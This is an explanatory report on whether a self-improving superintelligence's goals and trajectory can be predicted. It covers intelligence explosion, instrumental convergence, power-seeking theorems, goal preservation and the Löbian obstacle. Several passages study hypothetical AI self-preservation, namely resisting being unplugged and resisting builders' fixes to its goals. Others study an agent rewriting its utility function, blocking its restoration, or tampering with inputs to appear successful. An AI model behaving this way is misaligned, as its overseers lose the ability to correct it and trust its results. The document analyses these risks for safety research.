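# Can the long-run direction of a superintelligence be predicted, and what would determine it?

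## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. People usually ask whether anyone could build one, how soon, and whether the first years would be safe. But a superintelligence could change its own design, the changed system could do the same, and the process might go on for longer than any human institution has lasted. This report asks whether anyone can predict where that process would lead, and what its direction would depend on.

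Suppose a network of hospitals builds an AI system to decide how it spends its money and its doctors' time. The builders want the system to serve what patients care about, but they know they can't write that down in full, so they have it learn from complaints, surveys and the treatments people choose after a good explanation. When elderly patients keep choosing a shorter life at home over a longer one on a ward, it moves money from intensive care to home nursing. The builders also let it rewrite its own software. The first rewrite makes it a little quicker at reading scans, and engineers check every line. By the tenth, they check only samples. By the hundredth, the system has designed its own hardware, runs much more than hospitals, and reasons in concepts that no engineer can follow. Does it still serve what patients care about, and will it do so after another thousand rewrites?

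The rewrites are a case of self-improvement, in which a system changes its own design or builds successors to become more capable. Its trajectory is the course of its abilities, goals and effects on the world over many rounds of self-improvement. Two systems can have the same abilities at every point and still produce very different worlds because their goals differ.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The hospital system buys computers to plan better, and it plans better to serve patients. Of these three goals, only serving patients is final. "Capable" here means something close to what the philosopher Bostrom (2012) calls "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will*, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever those ends are.

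The hospital system is also value-responsive, meaning that its aims adjust to what humans value, or would value on reflection. The two can differ, so the builders have to decide which one counts. For example, a patient who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour might well want it after learning the facts.

Value-responsiveness makes changes in goals hard to identify from outside. When the system shifts money to home nursing, its final goal stays the same and only an instrumental goal changes, as Bostrom expects of any intelligent agent that learns something new. But if the system gives weight only to patients who fill in surveys after its sixtieth rewrite, and nobody intended this, it has undergone value drift, a change in final goals that the earlier version did not intend. In both cases, an observer would see money moving from one budget to another.

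### Actions, outcomes and goals

A forecast of the hospital system could cover its particular actions, such as which clinic it will close or which part of its code it will replace next. It could also cover the outcome the system will bring about, given its goals, or how the goals themselves will change. People confuse these three kinds of forecast, which differ greatly in how feasible they are.

A superintelligence's particular actions are mostly unpredictable, because a forecaster would often have to find the best plan unaided, and the system is used because people could not. Outcomes are easier to predict, just as a weak chess player who cannot guess a grandmaster's moves can still guess who will win. If the system aims to reduce deaths from infection and is very capable, fewer people will probably die of infection. But this forecast assumes that the system's goals stay the same. If they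 change, the forecast fails, and a more capable system will move the world further from what the forecaster expected.

So the long-run question depends on the system's goals, which are the hardest part to predict. Bostrom describes three ways to predict them. First, if the designers can make a system stably pursue the goal they chose, one can expect it to pursue that goal. Second, a system that starts as a detailed copy of a human brain may keep some of that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that making, running or enhancing the copy could easily corrupt them. Third, some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, would help with almost any final goal, so an observer can predict them while knowing next to nothing about the system's final goals.

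These grounds for prediction help little once a system has been rewritten a hundred times. Even if competent builders give it the goal they intended, that goal may not survive redesign. Inherited goals could likewise be corrupted at each enhancement. Shared instrumental goals would let an observer predict that the system will seek computers and electricity, but not what it will use them for. One of these instrumental goals is to keep one's final goals unchanged, and how far it applies is a large part of the dispute.

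The number of rewrites also matters, because a level of reliability that is acceptable for one rewrite can be far too low for a long series. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the final goals intact, independently of the others. The chance that they are all still intact is about 37% after 100 rewrites and under 1% after 500. With a 99.9% chance per rewrite, it is about 90% after 100 and 61% after 500. Real rewrites would not be independent or carry a fixed risk. A more capable version might guard its goals better than its predecessor did, or it might have more complicated goals and more ways to get them wrong.

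### Good's argument

The usual starting point for the idea of runaway self-improvement is a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make.

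A machine that can design a better machine does not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. The first machine might build one that is 10% better than itself, which builds one that is 1% better, which builds one that is 0.1% better, and so on. Each machine improves on the last, but the total improvement levels off at just over 11%. Good's conclusion depends on the gains not shrinking this quickly from one round to the next.

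Yudkowsky calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He explains it with a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron in a reactor goes on to produce. A reaction grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor shows that growth can depend heavily on a small difference in returns and on how quickly they arrive, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as evidence about minds.

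Yudkowsky then sets out a case for each possibility. Returns might shrink because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step forward. They might stay just above one, as they have in the world economy, where clever people have long reinvested their discoveries and growth has been steady. Or they might be much higher, because an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons, which humans never could. He leans towards fast growth, but grants that nobody yet understands the possible designs for minds well enough to calculate the point in advance, as Fermi did.

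All of this concerns capability. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that whether an AI's rise to great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals, which Good's argument does not address. The question of direction also does not depend on an explosion. It arises whether the hospital system takes a year or two centuries to complete its hundred rewrites. The pace matters a great deal because it determines how long people have to notice a change and correct it, but a slow trajectory can also lead to a terrible outcome.

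### AI that works on AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building AI. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Claude investigated how people and models carry them out, and a separate Claude model graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Over 90% of the work was graded "AI collaborates" or higher, and none was graded fully autonomous. The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads by this grading,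 and does not measure how much of the progress is Claude's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, measures how often its agents succeed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate on checks of training runs and a 75% failure rate on the code that runs finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is not a share of all research.

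OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the agents' running time in mid-August at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the hospital example, nobody in charge of the system can still follow its reasoning.

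METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI development at Anthropic had accelerated for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

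In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the doubling, if real, implies a much larger change in how fast the researchers work. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods in turn take both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour, so a threefold gain in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra settles on something like ten, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on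 itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will feed on itself is Yudkowsky's question about k, and a single year's data from one company is not enough to settle it.

### The candidate forces

Several forces might set the direction of a system like the one in the hospitals.

The system may try to pass its final goals unchanged to each new version. New understanding may interfere with this if the hundredth version describes the world in terms that have no exact counterpart for "patient" or "health". Curiosity, a drive that rewards discovery for its own sake, could draw the system towards whatever it has not yet explored. Science and better reasoning might bring very different minds to the same conclusions, perhaps about values as well as facts. People will influence the system for as long as it responds to what they want, though it will come to shape what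 they want too. Other hospitals will have their own systems, which may compete with this one, and the systems that gather the most resources may be the ones that last.

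## What an observer can predict about a more capable mind

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish, because they could play the moves they predicted, but predicting that it will win takes no such skill. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this difference in predictability to grow as AI systems get smarter.

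Chess ratings put a number on the forecast of the winner. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula needs only the difference in ratings, so someone who does not know how the pieces move could use it.

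The forecast also assumes that both players are trying to win, as they were in the games that produced their ratings. Suppose someone secretly changes the stronger program so that it looks for the moves most likely to lose. It is as skilled as before, but its expected score falls from 0.99 to nearly 0. If an observer is only 90% sure that the program is trying to win, the forecast drops to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and no rating lead can raise it above 0.90. With a very capable player, nearly all the remaining doubt about the result comes from doubt about its goal. Similarly, the hospital system's goals have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites, so a forecast that relies on them could not be more than 37% certain.

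### Vingean uncertainty

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure that it will succeed. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

An observer can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by comparing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, perhaps 5% for each of 20, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer makes the same prediction about either program's move on any given turn, but still expects Deep Blue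 to win and RandomBlue to lose.

If Deep Blue plays a move that looked poor, the move is probably better than it looked, because Deep Blue chose it after searching for a way to win. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just poor. Nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, but an observer can learn a little of it from a strong player's choices.

Chess is an unusually easy case, though. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The rules also settle what counts as winning. In the wider world, knowing a system's final goal lets an observer predict only what the goal mentions, which leaves most of the future open. The hospital system might reduce deaths from infection by using better vaccines, banning all visitors,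 or keeping patients sedated in sealed rooms, and a forecast of fewer such deaths would be correct in each case. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, observes that countless paths lead to any desirable state and that most of them are unsafe.

A self-improving system has the same problem with its own successors. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, an agent has to approve a more capable successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. When the hospital system's fiftieth version designs the fifty-first, it is in much the same position as the engineers who designed the first.

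### Instrumental convergence

An observer can infer some things about a mind without knowing its final goal. In another example from LessWrong, someone who found a well-made alien machine might recognise superconducting cables and conclude that the machine moves electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, extends this idea to behaviour.

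In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) calls these shared goals "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, so it will try to improve itself. More matter, energy, space and time would also help, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. All of this follows from the robot's goal and its skill at planning, without anyone programming it in.

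Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to become more consistent. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never end up better off. A self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove those that took little enough effort to fix, until it acted as if it were maximising a single measure of how good each outcome is. Bostrom is less sure that it would remove them all, because incoherent beliefs do an agent little harm if nobody is around to exploit them, and removing them takes effort. Consistency matters for prediction because it is hard to forecast the direction of a system whose goals conflict.

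In Bostrom's version, the shared instrumental goals are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach may gain nothing by expanding. The case for gathering resources depends heavily on how much an agent must give up to get them. If a single self-copying spacecraft could start settling a galaxy, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to launch one, because the materials could help defend the planet. Bostrom also considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

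### The theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

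One definition of a state's power is roughly the reward an agent could go on to earn from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead settle in the better of two states, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

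Such averages depend on which reward functions one includes, so the theorem counts cases instead. For any reward function, the cases are all the ways to reassign its numbers to the states. If one set of places where the agent could end up contains a copy of another, then under certain conditions at least as many of these reassignments make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

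Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or settle in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these possibilities. Shutting down gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If Pac-Man dies immediately, the only end state is a "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

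The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments with the right symmetries, and this part of it assumes the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and finds similar tendencies in any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and in many others that one can redirect by changing a parameter.

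A bigger limitation is that the count treats every reassignment as equally important, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they warn that engineers may struggle to specify a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. They also don't yet know when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else. Even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, the hospital system's could be an exception, particularly if its builders worked hard to make it one.

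### Gallow's reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what an observer could predict about a superintelligent agent, "Sia", while knowing nothing about its desires. Gallow assigns each complete way the world could go, including everything Sia does, a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and no possibility is favored in advance.

If Sia's desires are drawn at random, then in a single choice between two acts it is equally likely to choose either, even if one would bring it more resources. The draw might give Sia a strong dislike of gathering resources, or of interrupting whatever else it was doing, and an observer who claims to know nothing about Sia's desires can't leave those possibilities out.

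Gallow does find some biases in other kinds of choice. With three or more options, and desires drawn from a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over those results, so it is rarely very high or very low, and an act with one certain result is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of Sia choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

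In a series of choices, Sia also tends to keep its options open. Suppose there are 100 prizes, and Sia can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. There is only a one in a hundred chance that today's prize is its favourite, so it will probably wait. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple cases. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

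The preference for keeping options open and Turner and colleagues' theorem both rest on the fact that the best of many draws usually beats a single draw. But Gallow argues that this isn't a preference for survival or power in the ordinary sense. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices later, so random desires favour playing. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

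Gallow also objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires because they would have to sacrifice too much. Replying that a superintelligence could get such things with little sacrifice already assumes something about its desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

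This is a good objection to predictions made in complete ignorance, but it is much weaker against predictions about the hospital system, because nobody would choose that system's goals at random. Its builders want it to serve patients for decades, and more computers, nurses and drugs would nearly always let it help more of them. In one of Gallow's examples, a system only has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to gather resources would make the milk late. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful to an observer who already knows something about the goal, especially how far into the future it reaches and whether the system can ever have done enough.

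*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that makes success slightly more likely promotes the goal, Bostrom's paperclip maker always has a reason to check again that it has made enough. An agent that can be satisfied with near certainty, however, has a reason to stop.

### Popper on future knowledge

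The philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting the course of history is impossible in principle, against theories such as Marxism that claimed to have found laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version of his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, Popper reasoned, but "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries.

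Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that part of Popper's argument is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know and we don't, then we don't know them now. It doesn't follow that there will be much of it, or that we can say nothing about it. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Similarly, an observer could predict that the hospital system will find better antibiotics without being able to name one. Popper accepted some of this. He limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge influences, and he allowed predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow".

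Astronomers can say flatly that an eclipse will happen on a certain day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, and a system that keeps rewriting itself would not be stable or repetitive either. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The same caution applies to extending a graph of AI progress across a hundred rewrites.

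Popper's argument is a particular problem for forecasts about value-responsive systems. If a system's goal is fixed and clear, new knowledge changes only how it pursues the goal, and an observer may still be able to predict the result. But if builders want a system to do what people would value on reflection, its aims depend on facts and arguments that nobody has discovered yet. The builders may know the rule for changing those aims without knowing what the aims will become.

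### Rice's theorem and proofs about programs

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has.

No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the order "close the ward". Suppose a checker could do this. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P without printing P's output, waits for P to finish, and then prints the order. The new program prints the order if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that for all programs.

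Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. If a program can only print "keep the ward open" or "add a nurse", it will never order a closure. Engineers can design much larger programs to make proofs possible, for instance by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions so that it must end. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. Such a checker can be built never to approve a harmful program, though it will also fail to approve many harmless ones. The theorem is mainly an obstacle to building arbitrary programs and testing afterwards whether they are safe.

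Proofs would still leave much of the hospital system's behaviour uncovered. Engineers can specify "never orders a ward closed" exactly, but nobody knows how to specify "serves what patients care about" that way. A proof about the tenth version also doesn't cover the eleventh, unless the tenth can install only successors that come with their own proof.

### Chaos and control

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after roughly ten days. A superintelligence could forecast somewhat further ahead, but it could not measure the atmosphere perfectly.

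Some broad features remain predictable, such as which months will be warmer. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied systems whose details can be learned only by running them step by step. They found that some of these systems become predictable when they are described more coarsely.

An agent that can act also needs to forecast less. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through weather nobody predicted because it keeps correcting the temperature. If a capable system kept correcting course towards a fixed goal, the outcome could be much easier to predict than the events along the way. This works only if the system can notice problems and respond in time.

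Chaos might also affect a system's goals. If a small accident in an early rewrite could change what a system ends up pursuing, two nearly identical systems might develop completely different goals. Whether real systems are this sensitive is an empirical question.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy gives a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

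This resembles the point about Stockfish's moves. The proof shows at most that people cannot predict every decision, since even a beginner can guess some of a grandmaster's moves. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing each step it will take.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever" make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because a system can be unpredictable and still safe if every action open to it is acceptable. We can't predict Stockfish's next move, for example, but we know it will be legal because its programmers built in the rules. Limiting a superintelligence to acceptable actions is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the actions it should never take.

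### What remains predictable

Some predictions about actions hold despite all these arguments, and most of them concern what a system won't do. If current physics is right, a superintelligence will not send anything faster than light or turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. A proof about a system's design can rule out other actions for as long as that design stays in use. An observer can also expect a system with long-term, open-ended goals to seek more computing power. Bostrom cautions that the observer still wouldn't know how the system would get it, since it might use methods, or even physical phenomena, that no human has thought of.

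An observer can predict outcomes much further ahead, as long as the goal is known and stays the same. In an early comment on Vinge's work, quoted by Yampolskiy, Bostrom suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each set of values would define an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. The world would probably settle into one of these attractors, so an observer could narrow the far future to a fairly short list. But if the values drift over many rewrites of the superintelligence, the world may end up in a state that isn't on the list.

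The goals themselves are still hard to predict. The chess argument assumes a known goal, and among the shared instrumental goals, only goal preservation bears on whether that goal will last. If almost any final goal gives a system a reason to keep it, an observer could expect the goal to last without knowing what it is. An observer who did know the goal could then forecast outcomes across many rewrites of the system, provided the system can keep its goal while changing almost everything else about itself.

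## Whether a self-improving system would keep its goals

Suppose an AI system's only final goal is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can, and it discovers how to rewrite that goal. If it leaves the goal alone, it will make 100 cubes. If it rewrites itself to pursue its own happiness, it will make 40 cubes before it stops, and it will be very happy from then on. The system has to decide before the rewrite, while its only goal is still to make cubes. It would therefore leave the goal alone, because that produces more cubes and its future happiness doesn't count toward its current goal.

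The example, without the numbers, comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers who feel that an intelligent enough system would see that happiness is worth more. The cube maker could understand happiness perfectly, predict exactly how the rewritten version would feel, and still keep its goal without being mistaken about the world. It chooses the action that leads to the most cubes, and it isn't trying to work out which goal would be best to have. Its goal has reflective stability, meaning that the system would keep the goal even after examining it with the power to change it.

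Bostrom considers this reason for keeping one's goals even more basic than the reason for staying alive. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so a system may have no reason to preserve one particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

The argument depends on three assumptions about the system. First, it has a goal explicit enough to compare futures by, which many systems may not have. Second, it can foresee what a rewrite will do. If it believes that a rewrite will only speed up its arithmetic, it will accept the rewrite even if the change actually replaces its goal. Third, it judges each future by its current goal, not by the goal it would have after the rewrite.

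Even a system that meets all these conditions will sometimes change its goals on purpose. Suppose a supplier has enough titanium for 200 cubes but will only deal with systems that verifiably value keeping promises for its own sake. The cube maker would gain by adding promise-keeping as a final goal. Bostrom lists this kind of case along with three others. Other agents may have preferences about what the system's goals should be, the system may have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate, or storing part of its goal may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. In each case, the change serves the goals the system has at the time. But the second version of the system will judge the next change by its own goals, not the first version's, so a short-sighted system could approve each change in a series that it would have rejected as a whole.

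### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and looked for the cases where it fails. In their model an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses something to do in the world and also chooses the goal that will guide its next step. A goal is a utility function, which gives each step a score u between 0 and 1 depending on everything that has happened so far. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is

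V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10. Everitt and colleagues let the agent change itself in any way at any time, which gives it more power than a real system would have. They measure its success by the goal it started with.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future step by the goal it will have then. Such an agent does best by adopting a goal that gives every possible situation a score of 1, because it then earns the maximum total score whatever happens. They imagine a chess-playing system that finds a bug in its text interface and exploits the bug to type in a new utility function instead of a move. The system then has no reason to play well, and its only remaining aim may be to keep anyone from restoring the old function. They warn that such an agent could be hard to stop.

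An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but when it predicts its own behaviour, it assumes that it can never change. If the cube maker were like this, it would expect to make 100 cubes whether or not it rewrote its goal, so it would be indifferent to the rewrite. It might rewrite its goal by accident, or damage its own circuits, because it would not expect to make fewer cubes as a result.

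The third type, the realistic agent, judges outcomes by its present goal and understands that a changed version of itself would act differently. It compares 100 cubes with 40 and keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing the best possible actions by its original goal, every later version will too. If an agent that acted optimally installed a successor that would do worse in some possible situation, its expected total would fall, so installing that successor would not have been the best action. The next version must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that such an agent won't modify itself, but it assumes that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and show that however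 the agent breaks ties, it will make only changes that are harmless by the original goal.

In theory, then, a realistic agent could rewrite itself any number of times with no risk to its goal. The result assumes that the agent can predict exactly what each change will do, which is the assumption Everitt and colleagues would most like to relax. The theorem also covers only the agent's goal, not the information the goal relies on. The chess system would not change its goal, but it might still alter the chessboard program so that it always appeared to be winning.

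Goal preservation can also be unwelcome, because a realistic agent will resist its builders' attempts to fix a mistake in its original goal. Everitt and colleagues point out a related problem with systems that learn what to value. Suppose the builders of the hospital system give it the goal of minimising deaths and plan to replace this each month with whatever the latest surveys suggest. The system predicts that next month's goal will favour home nursing. By its present goal, home nursing scores 40 and continuing to fund intensive care scores 100, so it would do best to stop reading the surveys. The scores are the same as the cube maker's, but here preserving the goal means that the system stops responding to patients.

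The builders could avoid this by giving the system one permanent goal, to serve what patients care about, and having it treat the surveys as evidence of what that is. Reading the surveys would then help it achieve its goal, and it would have a reason to protect its ability to learn. A value-responsive system can therefore have a stable final goal, but only if that goal is to respond to what people value.

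### Trusting a smarter successor

A system that wants to keep its goals may not know how. The realistic agent knows what each rewrite will do, while a real system would have to work it out. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, an agent may not fully understand its own goals, and it has to predict and arrange its future self like any other part of the world. By Vinge's principle, an agent can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor's choices.

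Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, have mostly studied this question using agents that rely on formal proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a review of this work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They thought it unlikely that real systems would act only on proofs, but chose proofs because they knew of no better formal model of how to reason about a mind without simulating it.

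Suppose the fiftieth version of the hospital system takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal logic called T, that the action is harmless. It wants to build a fifty-first version that follows the same rule and uses the same logic, but finds proofs much faster. The fiftieth version can't check the new version's actions one by one, so it has to prove in general that whenever T proves an action harmless, the action really is harmless.

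Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, rules this out. It applies to any statement P and any formal system T that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So if the fiftieth version could prove its principle for every action, it could prove every action harmless, including poisoning the patients, and its logic would be useless. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the fiftieth version from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though nothing is wrong with the successor.

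The proof of the theorem assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true". The following argument can be carried out inside T. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and these two facts together give a proof of P. By the assumption, P is true. So if T proves L, then P is true, which is what L means. T has therefore proved L, and P follows from L and the fact that T proves it.

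*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Those logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

A stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the fiftieth version could approve a successor with a slightly weaker logic than its own. If each successor did the same, the hospital would end up with a long line of systems, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they also found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below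 a set level of logical strength. The paper suggests another partial solution, in which the new agent may only think, while the old one keeps control of what they do. For a system that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

The obstacle matters more if advanced systems would require proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic towards statistical learning, and a statistical system might accept 99.99% confidence in its successor. The obstacle is also weaker for such a system because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013.

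In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up Armstrong's observation and sketched proofs for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. The properties then repeat over time, as tiles repeat across a floor.

Their simplest result concerns an agent that decides in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. They assume that agents are rewarded only for what they do, not for how they think. Under that assumption, every plan that involves self-rewriting has an equivalent without it that looks the same from outside and does equally well, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. But because this agent has made all its decisions in advance, it never has to trust a later self that knows more.

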